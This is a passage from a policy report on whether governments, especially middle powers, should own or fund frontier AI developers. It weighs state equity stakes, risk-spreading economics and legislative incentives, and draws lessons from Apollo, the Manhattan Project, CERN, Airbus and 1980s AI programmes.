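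A middle power can buy into domestic developers, as Canada has done with Cohere, but these developers are not at the frontier. Leicht's plan prices roughly half of the middle powers' AI sector at $25 billion, which is 1.5 per cent of Anthropic's market value.

Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at Forrester Research, has suggested that if Washington took a stake, other countries might demand their own before letting AI companies into their markets. The EU's market is large enough for it to try. But if a company refused and left, Europeans would lose access to its models, which is what they were worried about. If the company agreed, the EU would probably get a small share of the profits. That could still be useful if AI moved income and tax revenue from Europe to American companies.

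### The state as owner and regulator

A government that owns shares has a reason to protect their price. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that the state should be a neutral referee and that giving it a stake in companies creates "a whole host of problems". If the United States owned half of Anthropic, for example, a safety order that cut the share price by 10 per cent would reduce the value of the Treasury's stake by $83 billion, and officials might hesitate to issue it.

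To avoid this, Sanders's bill tells the government's directors to put public aims first. But investors would pay less for shares in a company with those priorities, so the fund might be worth less the better the directors did their job. American Action Forum's *An end to AI competition* adds that directors with the same instructions would sit on the boards of rival companies. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating how rivals compete, but it is unclear how anyone would enforce this.

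Ownership could also increase the pressure for bailouts. The bill prohibits the fund from rescuing a failing company, but Congress could pay for a rescue from the general budget, as it did for banks in 2008. Voters who received yearly cheques from the fund would have a reason to demand a rescue. The government would also bear half of any fall in the companies' value, even though it would have paid nothing for its shares. This contradicts the claim by Sanders's office that the companies would bear such losses, "not the federal government".

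The evidence on political favouritism is discouraging. A Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel that it could face unpredictable consequences if it rejected the deal, according to notes cited in the lawsuit. The Los Angeles Times column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) argues that such stakes disadvantage rival companies and invite corruption. The Cato Institute counts 41 companies in which the administration has taken stakes, and DeHaven says it did so without Congress's approval. Trump has considered a government stake in Nvidia, in which he personally owns shares worth tens of millions of dollars. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments.

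Supporters of public stakes reply that a separate fund can keep politicians away from the shares. Alaska's fund has paid dividends for decades, although the amount fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Norway's oil fund invests only abroad and may hold no more than 10 per cent of the votes in any listed company, so the Norwegian state rarely regulates the companies it invests in and never controls them. An American AI fund would instead own large parts of one domestic industry. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that DeHaven also objects that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled.

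Non-voting shares would stop a president from using a stake to choose a company's directors. But officials could still pressure the company through contracts and export permits, and the Treasury would still gain from lenient regulation. A fund could reduce that conflict of interest by gradually selling its AI shares and buying a broad mix of others. This would be a sensible way to share the profits, but the government would no longer own much of any frontier developer.

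## Economic theory on public risk and on how legislatures fund projects

Private investors in a frontier developer expect a return that makes up for the risk of losing their money. Some economists have argued that governments can ignore this risk, which would justify a public programme at odds that private investors would refuse. Economists who study how legislatures choose and run such programmes are mostly less encouraging.

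### How spreading a risk makes it cheap

In 1970 Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind proved that when a government spreads a project's gains and losses over its taxpayers, the total cost of the risk falls towards zero as the number of taxpayers grows. They concluded that "the government should ignore uncertainty in evaluating public investments" (quoted in Gardner, 1979, *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*), which means it would need to consider only the average result it expects.

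The cost of a risk is the amount people would pay to avoid it. For one person with an even chance of winning or losing a small sum, it is roughly:

cost of risk = ½ × risk aversion × (sum at stake)²

A plausible risk aversion for someone who earns $50,000 a year is 0.00004. If a government stakes $12 billion, one year of the lower budget, on the toss of a coin, the cost depends on how many people share the result:

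| Taxpayers | Each wins or loses | Each would pay to avoid it | Total cost of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | $300 | $1.80 | $72 million |
| 80 million | $150 | $0.45 | $36 million |
| 400 million | $30 | $0.02 | $7 million |

Doubling the number of taxpayers halves each person's stake. Because the formula squares the stake, the amount each would pay falls to a quarter, and the total halves. Even with 40 million taxpayers, the total is only 0.6 per cent of the $12 billion.

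The theorem holds only if each person's share is very small. By the same formula, a coin toss for $500 billion would cost the 520 million people of the EU, Canada and Australia about $10 billion, or 2 per cent of the stake. It would cost Germany's 84 million people about $60 billion, or 12 per cent. A coalition can therefore bear the risk of the upper budget much more easily than a single country.

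### Returns that rise and fall with the economy

Arrow and Lind also assumed that the project's returns are independent of people's other income. Without this condition, spreading the risk hardly helps. Suppose the 40 million taxpayers earn $55,000 in a good year and $45,000 in a bad one, and the project pays each of them $300 in the good year and costs them $300 in the bad one, when they can least afford it. Each would pay about $62 to avoid the project's risk, instead of $1.80 if the returns were independent. That is $2.5 billion in total, a fifth of the stake. Spreading the same project over 80 million taxpayers only reduces the total to $2.4 billion.

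Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, showed that the tax system makes independence even harder to achieve. If a government uses a project's profits to lower the rate of income tax, people gain most in the years when they earn most, even if the project's returns are unrelated to the economy. They found that, except in some odd special cases, the theorem holds only if the project's returns reach people untaxed and none of the money finances public spending. A public AI developer that paid its profits to the treasury would not meet this condition.

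They also pointed out that some benefits don't divide among taxpayers. Secure access to AI is partly such a benefit. If the programme fails, every hospital and company in the country goes without it, and a larger population does not reduce the loss to each one.

These objections support "fair value" budgeting, which charges a public project what private investors would demand for bearing its market risk, the part of its risk that follows the whole economy. Governments often treat their own borrowing rate as the cost of a project's capital. Lucas (2012), in *Valuation of Government Policies and Projects*, objected that this implicitly treats market risk as costless. Lenders accept a low rate from a government because taxpayers stand behind the debt, however the government spends the money. The Congressional Budget Office's *Measuring the Cost of Government Activities That Involve Financial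 Risk* explains that if the project fails in a recession, taxpayers must cover the loss when their incomes are already low. Lucas and Phaup (2010), in *The Cost of Risk to the Government and Its Implications*, applied the argument to the US budget, and Bohn (2008), in his *Comment on Debbie Lucas and Marvin Phaup*, agreed that the budget should include the market value of such risks.

Whether government lending appears to make or lose money can depend on how its cost is estimated. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* covers $1.9 trillion of planned loans and guarantees. They would save taxpayers $15.3 billion by the standard method, which uses government borrowing rates, but cost $51.9 billion at fair value. The difference between the two estimates averages 3.5 cents per dollar lent, but it is 20.8 cents for guarantees to funds that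 invest in small businesses. Of the programmes covered, those guarantees are probably the most similar to an investment in a young AI company.

Critics of fair value reply that the government never pays the extra charge to anyone, so including it overstates the deficit. This is a reasonable point about bookkeeping, but taxpayers still bear the risk, and they may be worse placed to bear it than shareholders. *Institutional Economics Meets the Cost of Capital* notes that private investors usually have limited liability and can sell their stake. A German taxpayer who loses faith in a public programme has to keep paying for it, whereas a shareholder in Anthropic can leave the same day. Most governments still use their borrowing rate, according to Lucas (2023) in *Reflections on What Financial Economics Can and Cannot Teach Us*.

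Profits from selling an AI model almost certainly don't meet the independence condition. Companies buy more AI when business is good, and if AI raises productivity as forecasters expect, national income and the developer's profits will rise together. Secure access to AI, however, is worth most when the US government has cut off access to American models and the economy is suffering. This makes it a form of insurance, so allowing for risk properly would raise its value. Shares in a developer could also act as insurance if AI moved income from a country's workers to the owners of AI companies. A government should therefore demand a high return if it wants the programme for its profits, but can accept a low one if it wants protection.

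### The odds a programme would need

Suppose a $500 billion programme produces a company worth V with probability p, and otherwise produces nothing. It breaks even when:

p × V = $500 billion

To be worthwhile on commercial grounds, the programme needs a 40 per cent chance of success if success means a company worth $1.25 trillion, as OpenAI was in November. If the company is worth half as much, the programme needs an 80 per cent chance. If the company is worth less than $500 billion, the programme would not be worthwhile commercially even if success were certain.

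The programme can be justified at lower odds of success if it also provides benefits that nobody sells, such as protection against losing access to American models. If a year-long cut-off from those models cost the EU, Canada and Australia 1 per cent of their combined income, they would lose $260 billion. With an even chance of one such cut-off during the programme's life, a domestic frontier model that prevented the loss would be worth another $130 billion on average. If the cut-off cost 5 per cent of income, that added value would be $650 billion.

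Delay raises the odds again, because money that comes back after five years is worth less than money today. The difference is a factor of 1.28 at an interest rate of 5 per cent and 1.76 at 12 per cent. The lower rate is roughly what a government pays to borrow, and the higher one is a guess at what private investors would want from a young technology company.

| | Needed if V is $1.25 trillion | Needed if V is $625 billion |
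|---|---|---|
| Company only, no delay | 40% | 80% |
| Company only, five-year delay at 5% | 51% | impossible |
| Company only, five-year delay at 12% | 70% | impossible |
| Company plus $130 billion of secure access, no delay | 36% | 66% |
| Company plus $650 billion of secure access, no delay | 26% | 39% |

A failed programme would probably leave something of value. If governments could recover $100 billion from its chips, buildings and staff, the required odds would fall from 40 per cent to about 35. But the table overstates the value of access if a cheaper model that follows the frontier could do part of the job. If such a model prevented four-fifths of the damage from a cut-off, the frontier programme's access benefit would be only the remaining fifth, or $26 billion instead of $130 billion. The required odds would then be 39 per cent, almost the same as with no access benefit.

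The result therefore depends mostly on how bad a cut-off would be and how much of the damage a follower could prevent. The 40 per cent chance assigned to a new public developer is also a guess, and the calculation assumes that governments would run the programme sensibly once it started.

### Why legislatures fund the wrong projects

Cohen, Noll and colleagues (1991), in *The Technology Pork Barrel*, studied six American programmes to develop commercial technology, from communications satellites to synthetic fuels. "Pork barrel" is an American term for public spending that politicians secure for their own districts. The economists accepted that companies do too little research, because competitors and customers get much of the benefit. But legislators gain far more votes by bringing home jobs and contracts than by correcting this. The book concludes that political forces "severely" constrain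 the pursuit of economic efficiency (quoted in Wallsten, *The R&D Boondoggle*).

Their account explains why programmes start too easily. A public worry, such as the price of oil, creates demand for action, and politicians can respond with a technology programme. The contracts arrive within a year or two, while the results take a decade, so the politicians who approve the programme get the credit long before anyone knows whether it works. Contractors strengthen their position by spreading the work over many districts. In Michaud's *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, an interview about the book, Cohen added that researchers learn to prefer big projects because small ones are easy to cut, while a large enough project becomes "a monster in its own right".

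Cohen considered four of the six programmes failures. She criticised officials for not changing their plans after they learned that a technology was not working. In one case, they let the rising costs of a demonstration nuclear reactor take money from research that might have been useful later. She did not fault the programmes for never making money, since research is uncertain.

Cohen and Noll (1995), in *Privatizing Public Research*, argued that governments tend not only to keep bad projects but also to drop good ones. Cancelling a failing project eliminates jobs, so officials avoid it. A successful project takes customers from existing companies, which then complain that the state is picking winners. According to Noll (2003), in *Federal R&D in the Antiterrorist Era*, the government cancelled two initially successful programmes, in broadcast satellites and solar cells, when they began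 to create losers. For the same reason, officials avoid testing several competing approaches at once, although this is often the best way to find one that works.

Contracts make it harder to change direction. Nobody can specify the result of research in advance, so the government usually agrees to reimburse the contractor's costs and audits them in detail to prevent waste. Cohen and Noll found that some companies kept government work in separate buildings with separate staff so that the government's rules would not slow down the rest of the business.

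Not all public programmes have these problems. In a defence of public investment, The American Prospect pointed out that the US National Institutes of Health and the Pentagon's research agency award large sums with little interference from Congress. It also argued, partly from Cohen and Noll's own data, that local interests matter least for very small and very large projects. Small ones offer a district too little to fight over, while very large ones attract so much attention that legislators vote by party and ideology.

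### Shared bills and expected rescues

Barry Weingast, Kenneth Shepsle and Christopher Johnsen showed in 1981 why projects can grow too large even when every legislator knows the costs. Each region receives all the local benefits of its project but pays only part of the cost. Suppose ten regions share a country's taxes equally, and a $1 billion extension to a data centre would bring its region $300 million in wages and other income. The region pays only $100 million of the cost, so its representatives want the extension. If all ten regions get one, each pays $1 billion in total and gains $300 million. They would all be better off with no extensions, but a region that gave up only its own would be $200 million worse off.

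Joint projects between countries often have a formal version of this problem. Members demand *juste retour*, or fair return: each should get contracts worth about what it pays in. The European Space Agency has long worked this way. The rule keeps members willing to pay, but managers may have to choose a supplier for its nationality instead of its price or quality.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai described a different source of waste. He observed that state companies in socialist economies could count on the government to cover their losses, and called this a soft budget constraint. Managers who expect a rescue have little reason to control costs or admit mistakes.

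Even a sensible minister can end up rescuing a programme. Suppose a programme has spent $250 billion and needs another $250 billion to finish, but the finished company will clearly be worth only $300 billion. The programme loses $200 billion overall, so nobody should have started it. But the first $250 billion is gone either way, and finishing brings in $50 billion more than it costs from that point, so the minister is right to continue. Managers can foresee this, which gives them an incentive to spend quickly and report bad news late.

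The break-even odds change in the same way. A programme that at the start needed a 40 per cent chance of producing a $1.25 trillion company needs only a 20 per cent chance once it has spent half the money. Outside observers cannot tell whether a government is continuing because the remaining odds are good enough or because it cannot bear to stop.

### What this implies for an AI programme

A frontier programme spends most of its money before it has much to show, can use only a few sites, and has competitors that move faster than the annual budget cycle.

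Early spending helps to get a programme started because local politicians want construction contracts. But much less of the money would stay at home than in a typical public works project. If Leicht's compute budget were split between equipment and buildings as in *CERN for AI*, about $210 billion of his $500 billion would go on chips and connections, mostly from foreign suppliers. Contracts could then return at most about 58 per cent of what members paid in. Germany would owe about $25 billion a year and could expect work worth perhaps $14 billion. Members that insisted on fair return would probably seek the difference in other forms, such as jobs, access to the models or national quotas on staff.

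The small number of sites makes this harder. Juijn and colleagues wanted at most five, so at least 24 of the 29 countries in Leicht's starting coalition would host none. If Weingast and colleagues are right about how legislatures share out projects, members will demand too many sites and get a scattered, inefficient network. But if the engineers refuse to scatter the chips, most members will pay and get nothing visible in return, so they may approve too little money or none.

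Payments to reluctant members could solve this, and that is the purpose of Leicht's $80 billion for political support. Drazen and Ilzetzki (2011) argue in *Kosher Pork* that such spending can help a legislature pass measures that a crisis requires when its members disagree about how serious it is. This makes the $80 billion easier to defend, though the same payments would be just as effective at winning support for a bad programme.

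A public programme with steady funding could still fall behind fast-growing competitors. Anthropic's compute bill is due to triple within a year, so a programme on a constant budget would shrink to a third of its size relative to Anthropic by the next annual budget. Its managers would have to ask for more money just when they had least to show. They would also be tempted to cut experiments and put the money into one impressive training run, much as officials protected the demonstration reactor over research. A good model depends on those experiments, so cutting them could ruin the model while making the programme look more active.

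Kornai's argument suggests that a failing programme would be very hard to stop, whereas Cohen's suggests that it could lose its funding quickly because political interest fades. She said that when oil became cheap, money for alternative energy "dropped like a rock". An order like the one in June might similarly create support for a public AI programme that disappears a year after access returns.

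Both could be right about different parts of the same programme. Local employees, suppliers and elected representatives would defend the data centres, but few people outside the research team would defend the experiments. A government under pressure would therefore probably keep the buildings and cut the research. The programme would then become a public computing service or a developer behind the frontier, while still costing as much as a small frontier developer. This seems more likely than either cancelling the whole programme or supporting an obvious failure for decades.

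A programme costing $12 billion a year would be small enough for ministers to trade away in ordinary bargaining over sites and contracts. At $125 billion, it would be a national political issue, and The American Prospect's argument suggests that parties would support or oppose it according to their beliefs about the state and the United States. That might protect it from the worst local deals, but a change of government would be more dangerous to it.

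Better rules could reduce some of these problems if governments adopted them before signing the first contracts. The American Prospect cited the commission that chose which US military bases to close, whose list Congress could reject only as a whole. An independent board could choose data centre sites in the same way. Releasing money in stages would make it easier to stop a failing programme, but compute costs more without long contracts, and researchers may not leave secure jobs for a programme that could close in a year.

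### The case for public missions

In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), the economist Mariana Mazzucato argued that governments have often created new markets by funding risky technology that private investors would not, including the internet and much of the technology that makes smartphones useful. She rejects the view that governments are clumsy investors and should only correct market failures. She wants them to set ambitious missions, let many organisations compete to achieve them, and take a share of the profits. On this view, it is unfair to judge a public investor by its failures alone, because venture capital funds also lose money on most of their investments and rely on a few large successes to pay for the rest.

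The National Academies' *Government Support for Civilian Technology* gives some support to this view. It credits US public agencies with a direct role in creating the country's aircraft, computer and modern farming industries. In computing, government helped as a customer as well as a funder. The military bought early computers when hardly anyone else wanted them, and its orders gave companies a reason to improve later models.

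Mazzucato's argument is strongest against Cohen and Noll's on what counts as failure. A programme that loses money may still train researchers and lead to new companies, and a government that insists that every project succeed will fund only projects that would have happened anyway. Her argument also strengthens the case for owning the developer, because a state that pays for research without keeping shares has no large gains to offset its losses.

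But private investors in 2026 are not too timid to fund frontier AI. They have given Anthropic $141 billion. A middle power could still have a good reason for a programme, since those investors have no interest in guaranteeing its access to AI. Securing that access could be a mission in Mazzucato's sense. Her approach would then favour paying several teams to try different ways of doing so, perhaps including cheaper models and new technical methods. It gives much less support to spending $500 billion on one attempt to repeat what American companies have already done.

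## The record of large public technology projects

Supporters of public AI often point to the atomic bomb and the Moon landings, which the US government funded quickly and on an enormous scale. Other public projects lost their funding halfway, or kept it and produced little that anyone used. Cost alone does not explain the difference. Congress paid for the atomic bomb even though it cost fifteen times the first estimate, but later cancelled a physics laboratory that took less than a thousandth of the federal budget.

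### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946. An early estimate had been $148 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The historian Alex Wellerstein puts the project's wartime cost at $30–50 billion in today's money, depending on the inflation adjustment.

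| | Cost at the time | Cost in 2008 dollars | Fiscal years | Peak share of GDP | Peak share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $2.2 billion | $22 billion | 5 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Apollo | $19.4 billion | $98 billion | 14 | 0.4% | 2.2% |

Congress did not object to the overrun because hardly any of its members knew about it. The Secretary of War discouraged those who asked, and in February 1944 the congressional leadership in effect gave the army unlimited funding. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* reports that Congress authorised $800 million that year through an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew. That is roughly $12 billion in today's money, the same as the lower budget. A government would have to defend spending that much on a public AI programme openly every year.

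Secrecy and haste also let the managers pay for competing methods. Nobody knew which way of enriching uranium would work on an industrial scale, so the managers built huge plants for two methods, which together took 52 per cent of the money. Noll's complaint that officials avoid testing rival approaches does not apply here, probably because no legislator could call one of the plants a waste.

With the war over, spending fell rapidly after autumn 1945, but the government still wanted nuclear weapons. A civilian commission took over the plants in January 1947, and the United States has paid for a nuclear arsenal ever since.

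Britain's own bomb is a closer precedent for a middle power. British scientists had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was feasible but would be very risky for a country at war to attempt, and they passed their findings to the Americans. Many of them then worked on the Manhattan Project. In 1946 Congress banned sharing nuclear secrets, even with Britain. Clement Attlee's government decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb. By the time it left office in 1951, it had spent nearly £100 million on the project, mostly without parliament's knowledge. That was roughly 0.2 per cent of GDP a year, a slightly smaller share than the lower budget would take from Britain today. Winston Churchill's government tested the bomb in 1952.

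So a middle power has paid to replace an American technology after losing access to it, but Britain was copying a fixed design. A bomb like the one the Americans dropped in 1945 was still a formidable weapon seven years later, while a seven-year-old AI model would be of little use.

### Apollo's rise and fall

Apollo, the programme that landed astronauts on the Moon, cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. The Congressional Research Service's total is lower because it starts from a narrower NASA figure and adjusts for general inflation, while The Planetary Society uses an index of aerospace costs. Apollo's cost can also be measured as a share of the economy. The same share would have been $655 billion in 2020, according to a dataset compiled by Casey Dreier of The Planetary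 Society, and would be around $1 trillion today. An "Apollo-sized" AI plan could therefore mean anything from about $145 billion to $1 trillion.

Apollo's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing. NASA, the US space agency, accounted for more than 3 per cent of federal spending every year from 1964 to 1967, with a peak of 4.4 per cent. After inflation, its budget fell by nearly half between 1964 and 1970, and by two-thirds between 1964 and 1975. In 1970, NASA cancelled the last three planned landings. Its 1973 budget proposal stated that Apollo had accomplished its objectives and needed no more money.

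Apollo's early surge in funding mattered as much as the total. Dreier (2026) found in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* that Apollo's funding rose tenfold in its first few years, to about $42 billion a year in today's money, so engineers could work on many hard problems at once. Artemis, NASA's current Moon programme, has had roughly level funding since 2017, averaging about $6 billion a year. Its first landing is due in 2028, eleven years after the start, compared with eight for Apollo. A Moon programme can still succeed if it is slow, but a slow AI programme would probably never catch up because the frontier keeps moving.

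The Congressional Research Service compared both projects with American energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s, which cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years but never took more than 0.1 per cent of GDP a year. It found three differences besides money:

- The bomb and the Moon landing answered military or strategic threats. The threat behind energy research was mostly economic, and seemed less urgent when oil became cheap.
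- Each of the two successful projects had a single, clear goal. Energy research had to make energy cheap, clean and secure, and these aims sometimes conflicted.
- The government itself was the customer for bombs and spacecraft, while new energy technology had to sell on the open market.

A frontier AI programme fits neither pattern neatly. If it served only ministries and the armed forces, the government would be its customer and could keep funding it without any commercial sales. If it had to attract business customers, it would face the same market test as energy research. The programme would have no point at which anyone could declare its goal met and end the funding, even though that goal sounds as clear as a Moon landing. This makes it harder to justify to a parliament than Apollo, whose supporters knew that the spending would end.

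### What Americans thought of the bill

For most of its life, Apollo was funded without majority public support. In May 1961, Gallup told people that a Moon landing might cost $40 billion, or about $225 per person, and asked whether they wanted to spend it (wording from National Research Council, *Pathways to Exploration*, 2014). Pessimists Archive's *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing* reports that 33 per cent were in favour and 58 per cent against. The question may have made Apollo look worse than it was, since it ended up costing only about two-thirds of the $40 billion.

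Answers also depended on whether the question mentioned money. In 1967 the pollster Harris found 43 per cent in favour of the Moon landing and 46 per cent against, according to HuffPost. When Harris asked that year whether the space programme was worth $4 billion a year, 54 per cent said it was not. Polling on a national AI model could be similarly misleading if the question doesn't name a price.

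Throughout the 1960s, between 45 and 60 per cent of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space, according to polls collected in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003). Many preferred to spend the money on job training or on reducing pollution and poverty. Only one poll at the time found that a majority thought Apollo was worth its cost, with 53 per cent saying so in July 1969, the month of the first landing. By April 1970 that share had fallen to 39 per cent, with 56 per cent disagreeing, according to The New Atlantis. Since the 1980s, majorities looking back have said that the landings were worth it.

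The day before the first Moon landing mission took off, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led a march of poor Black families and mule-drawn wagons to the launch site in Florida. Up to 150 people took part, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon, Many African Americans Sought Economic Justice Instead*. Abernathy told NASA's chief, Thomas Paine, that the money should go to feeding, clothing and housing people. Paine answered that he would not launch the rocket if cancelling the launch could solve poverty, according to Face2Face Africa. His answer avoided Abernathy's point about how the country chose to spend its money. But the protest can hardly have caused the cuts to NASA's budget, because the budget had already been falling for years.

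Launius concludes that Apollo went ahead for "hard-edged political reasons", mostly related to the Cold War, and that the sense of crisis behind it soon faded. A public AI programme might likewise start without broad support if party leaders agreed it was necessary. Apollo benefited because Congress committed early and most of the money was spent before agreement among political leaders weakened. A programme with constant or rising costs would need that agreement to last much longer.

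### What an Apollo-sized share would buy

The upper budget would take 0.39 per cent of American GDP, almost exactly the share that the Manhattan Project and Apollo took at their peaks. Any other funder would pay a larger share. Leicht's coalition would pay 0.48 per cent for four years in a row, while Germany alone would pay six times Apollo's peak share and Britain seven times. Even the lower budget would cost Canada 0.5 per cent of its GDP, more than Apollo's peak share in the United States.

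Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a newsletter by Epoch AI, worked out how much computing power such shares would buy. They used the peak for all of NASA, 0.8 per cent of GDP, which came to $244 billion a year in 2025. They assumed that the US government would pay this for three years, that 80 per cent would go on chips, and that each year's chips would do 30 per cent more work per dollar than the last. The calculation has two steps:

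- 0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) = $779 billion of chips at 2025 performance
- $779 billion × 1.76 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds = 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

The performance figure assumes that chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed, and 8.64 million seconds is 100 days. The resulting training run would be about 5,600 times larger than that of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Berg and Ho's headline figure is higher, at 2 × 10²⁹ operations, or 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used, because a second method based on Nvidia's sales gave 3 × 10²⁹.

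By the first method, three years of the upper budget would buy a run of about 6 × 10²⁸ operations, and three years of the lower budget about 6 × 10²⁷. These are maximum figures. Leicht's plan would spend less than 60 per cent of its money on compute, including the buildings.

The calculation is encouraging for the United States because Berg and Ho assumed that the US government could combine the chips that American companies already had or were about to buy. They estimated that this would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power as it would otherwise have. Other countries, such as Germany and Canada, have few such chips to combine. They would have to buy nearly all the chips they needed, at prices their own orders might push up. Berg and Ho also deliberately left out politics by assuming ample money and support.

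### The Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider would have been the world's largest particle accelerator, with an 87-kilometre ring of magnets in a tunnel south of Dallas, Texas. Ronald Reagan approved it in 1987 at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. By 1991 the official estimate was $8.25 billion. Part of the increase came from inflation and part from design changes, made after studies suggested that the magnets' openings were too narrow to keep the particle beams stable. By 1993 estimates had passed $10 billion.

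The House of Representatives voted to cancel the collider in 1992, but the Senate rescued it. In October 1993 the House voted against it again, by about two to one, and the Senate gave way. The government had spent about $2 billion and dug 23 kilometres of tunnel.

Deficit politics is the simplest explanation for the collider's cancellation. Many members of the new Congress had campaigned on cutting the deficit, and the collider was an easy target because few voters understood what it was for. The end of the Cold War had also weakened the argument that American leadership in physics mattered for security. But the collider would have cost only around $640 million in the following year, or 0.04 per cent of federal spending. The lower budget would take about four times that share today.

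Others blame management. *Tunnel Visions* (2015), a history by Michael Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb, describes how physicists used to running their own laboratories clashed with the Energy Department and with managers from the defence industry. The project started with a new laboratory on an empty site, without an experienced organisation behind it. For a long time its managers could not produce a cost estimate that Congress trusted. A public AI developer would also be a new organisation, with the same conflict between researchers who want freedom and officials who must account for the money.

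The project also lacked foreign partners. The Energy Department had counted on about $1.7 billion from abroad, but the largest foreign pledge was India's $50 million. Japan, the department's main hope, never committed. The United States had designed the collider as a national project to restore American leadership and only then asked other countries to help pay, which gave them little reason to agree.

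In June 1993 the House saved the International Space Station's predecessor by a single vote, a day before it voted heavily against the collider. The station was more expensive and had also gone far over budget, which suggests that partners mattered more than cost. Europe, Japan and Canada had signed agreements to take part in the station, so cancelling it would have broken promises to allies. The station also had contractors in many states, whereas most of the about 25 states that had offered sites for the collider lost interest after Texas won. Still, the station's survival is weak evidence for any theory, since a single absent member could have changed the result.

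### CERN's smaller, steadier budget

In 2012, the CERN laboratory near Geneva found the Higgs boson, one of the main things the Super Collider was meant to look for. CERN's members pay according to their national income, under a 1953 treaty. Its annual budget is about 1.3 billion Swiss francs ($1.6 billion). Germany pays the largest share, about a fifth, which is around 0.006 per cent of its GDP.

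CERN's treaty makes cancellation difficult. A member government can argue for a smaller budget in CERN's council, but its parliament cannot cancel a single machine to save money the way Congress could. The country would have to leave CERN, and its scientists would lose their place there. Spain left in 1969, mainly because of the cost, and rejoined in 1983.

Even so, the funding was not completely secure. In 1996, two years after approving the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's members cut their contributions, largely because Germany was struggling to pay for reunification. In 2001 a review found that the collider would cost about 18 per cent more than planned. CERN borrowed money, cut other research and postponed completion from 2005 to 2008.

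CERN could wait because the Super Collider had been cancelled and nobody else was building a comparable machine. A three-year delay would ruin an AI programme that was trying to reach the frontier. If the price of a leading cluster rises 1.9-fold a year, as Abecassis and colleagues assume, it would be almost seven times as high after three years.

The lower budget is also more than seven times CERN's budget, and the upper budget nearly 80 times. Finance ministers rarely look closely at CERN because it costs only 0.006 per cent of GDP, but they would notice the upper budget, which is 0.5 per cent. A treaty like CERN's could protect an AI programme from annual budget fights, so the plans named after CERN are right to include one. But CERN's experience does not show that governments would keep to such a treaty if the payments were 80 times larger.

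### Airbus and its repayable loans

France and West Germany founded Airbus in 1970 to build and sell aircraft. Its member governments paid much of the cost of developing each new model through launch aid, a loan that the company repays through a levy on every aircraft of that model it sells. If the model sells badly, the governments lose some or all of their money.

A government that lends $1 billion to an aircraft maker and charges $2.5 million per aircraft sold recovers the loan after 400 sales. Further sales cover the interest and then earn a profit. Britain lent £250 million in 1984 for the A320, a short-haul aircraft that became one of the best-selling airliners in history, and recovered more than the full loan. But Germany had recovered only about a third of its €942 million loan for the A380, a giant airliner, when Airbus announced in 2019 that it would stop production.

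The first years were difficult for Airbus too. It sold very few aircraft in the mid-1970s and did not deliver more than Boeing, its American rival, until 2003. Britain left the project in 1969 and rejoined ten years later. Governments kept paying partly because each had factories to protect. British workers made the wings, while French and German workers assembled the aircraft. Airlines also wanted an alternative to American suppliers, and Airbus earned enough from selling to airlines that it needed less government help over time.

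Launch aid also caused a trade dispute with the United States that lasted 17 years. The World Trade Organization ruled that some of the aid was an illegal subsidy, and in 2019 the United States put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods. A subsidised European AI developer that won customers from OpenAI or Anthropic could expect similar complaints from the US government, which could also restrict its access to chips.

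Launch aid loans would suit AI poorly because models go out of date so quickly. Airbus has sold versions of the A320 for almost 40 years, but a frontier model may bring in revenue for only months before a better one replaces it. Under a 10 per cent levy on sales, the developer would have to sell $120 billion of AI services to repay one year of the lower budget. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion. Launch aid could still work for a developer with steady customers and modest costs, and ministers would at least learn early if nobody wanted the product.

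### Three computing programmes of the 1980s

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. The machines were meant to draw conclusions from stored facts, using many processors at once, and eventually to understand ordinary language. The project alarmed Western governments, much as the June order did in 2026, and Britain and the United States started their own programmes in 1983.

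| | Public money | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–92 | about $400 million | Computers that reason and understand language | Working prototypes and trained researchers, but almost no commercial use |
| Alvey, Britain, 1983–88 | £200 million, plus £150 million from companies | Better chips, software and AI through joint research | Good research and new partnerships, but no recovery of the computer industry |
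| Strategic Computing, United States, 1983–93 | about $1 billion | AI for the armed forces, such as a self-driving vehicle | Useful planning software and parallel computers, but no general machine intelligence |

Japan's Fifth Generation project had long-term funding, which many public programmes lack. The government gave less than the planners had first hoped for, but paid for the full ten years. The engineers built fast machines with as many as 512 processors, but these worked best with an unusual style of programming that few companies used.

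Meanwhile, ordinary computers caught up. In their textbook *Computer Architecture*, John Hennessy and David Patterson estimate that the speed of microprocessors grew by about 52 per cent a year from 1986. At that rate, a special-purpose machine that starts out ten times faster than an ordinary one loses its whole lead in five and a half years:

1.52⁵·⁵ ≈ 10

Over ten years, ordinary chips became about 66 times faster. Companies such as Intel could pay for this because they sold millions of chips to offices and homes, and customers could keep their existing software. No government research programme could match that. Around 1987, the same improvement destroyed the market for American computers built specially for AI programs.

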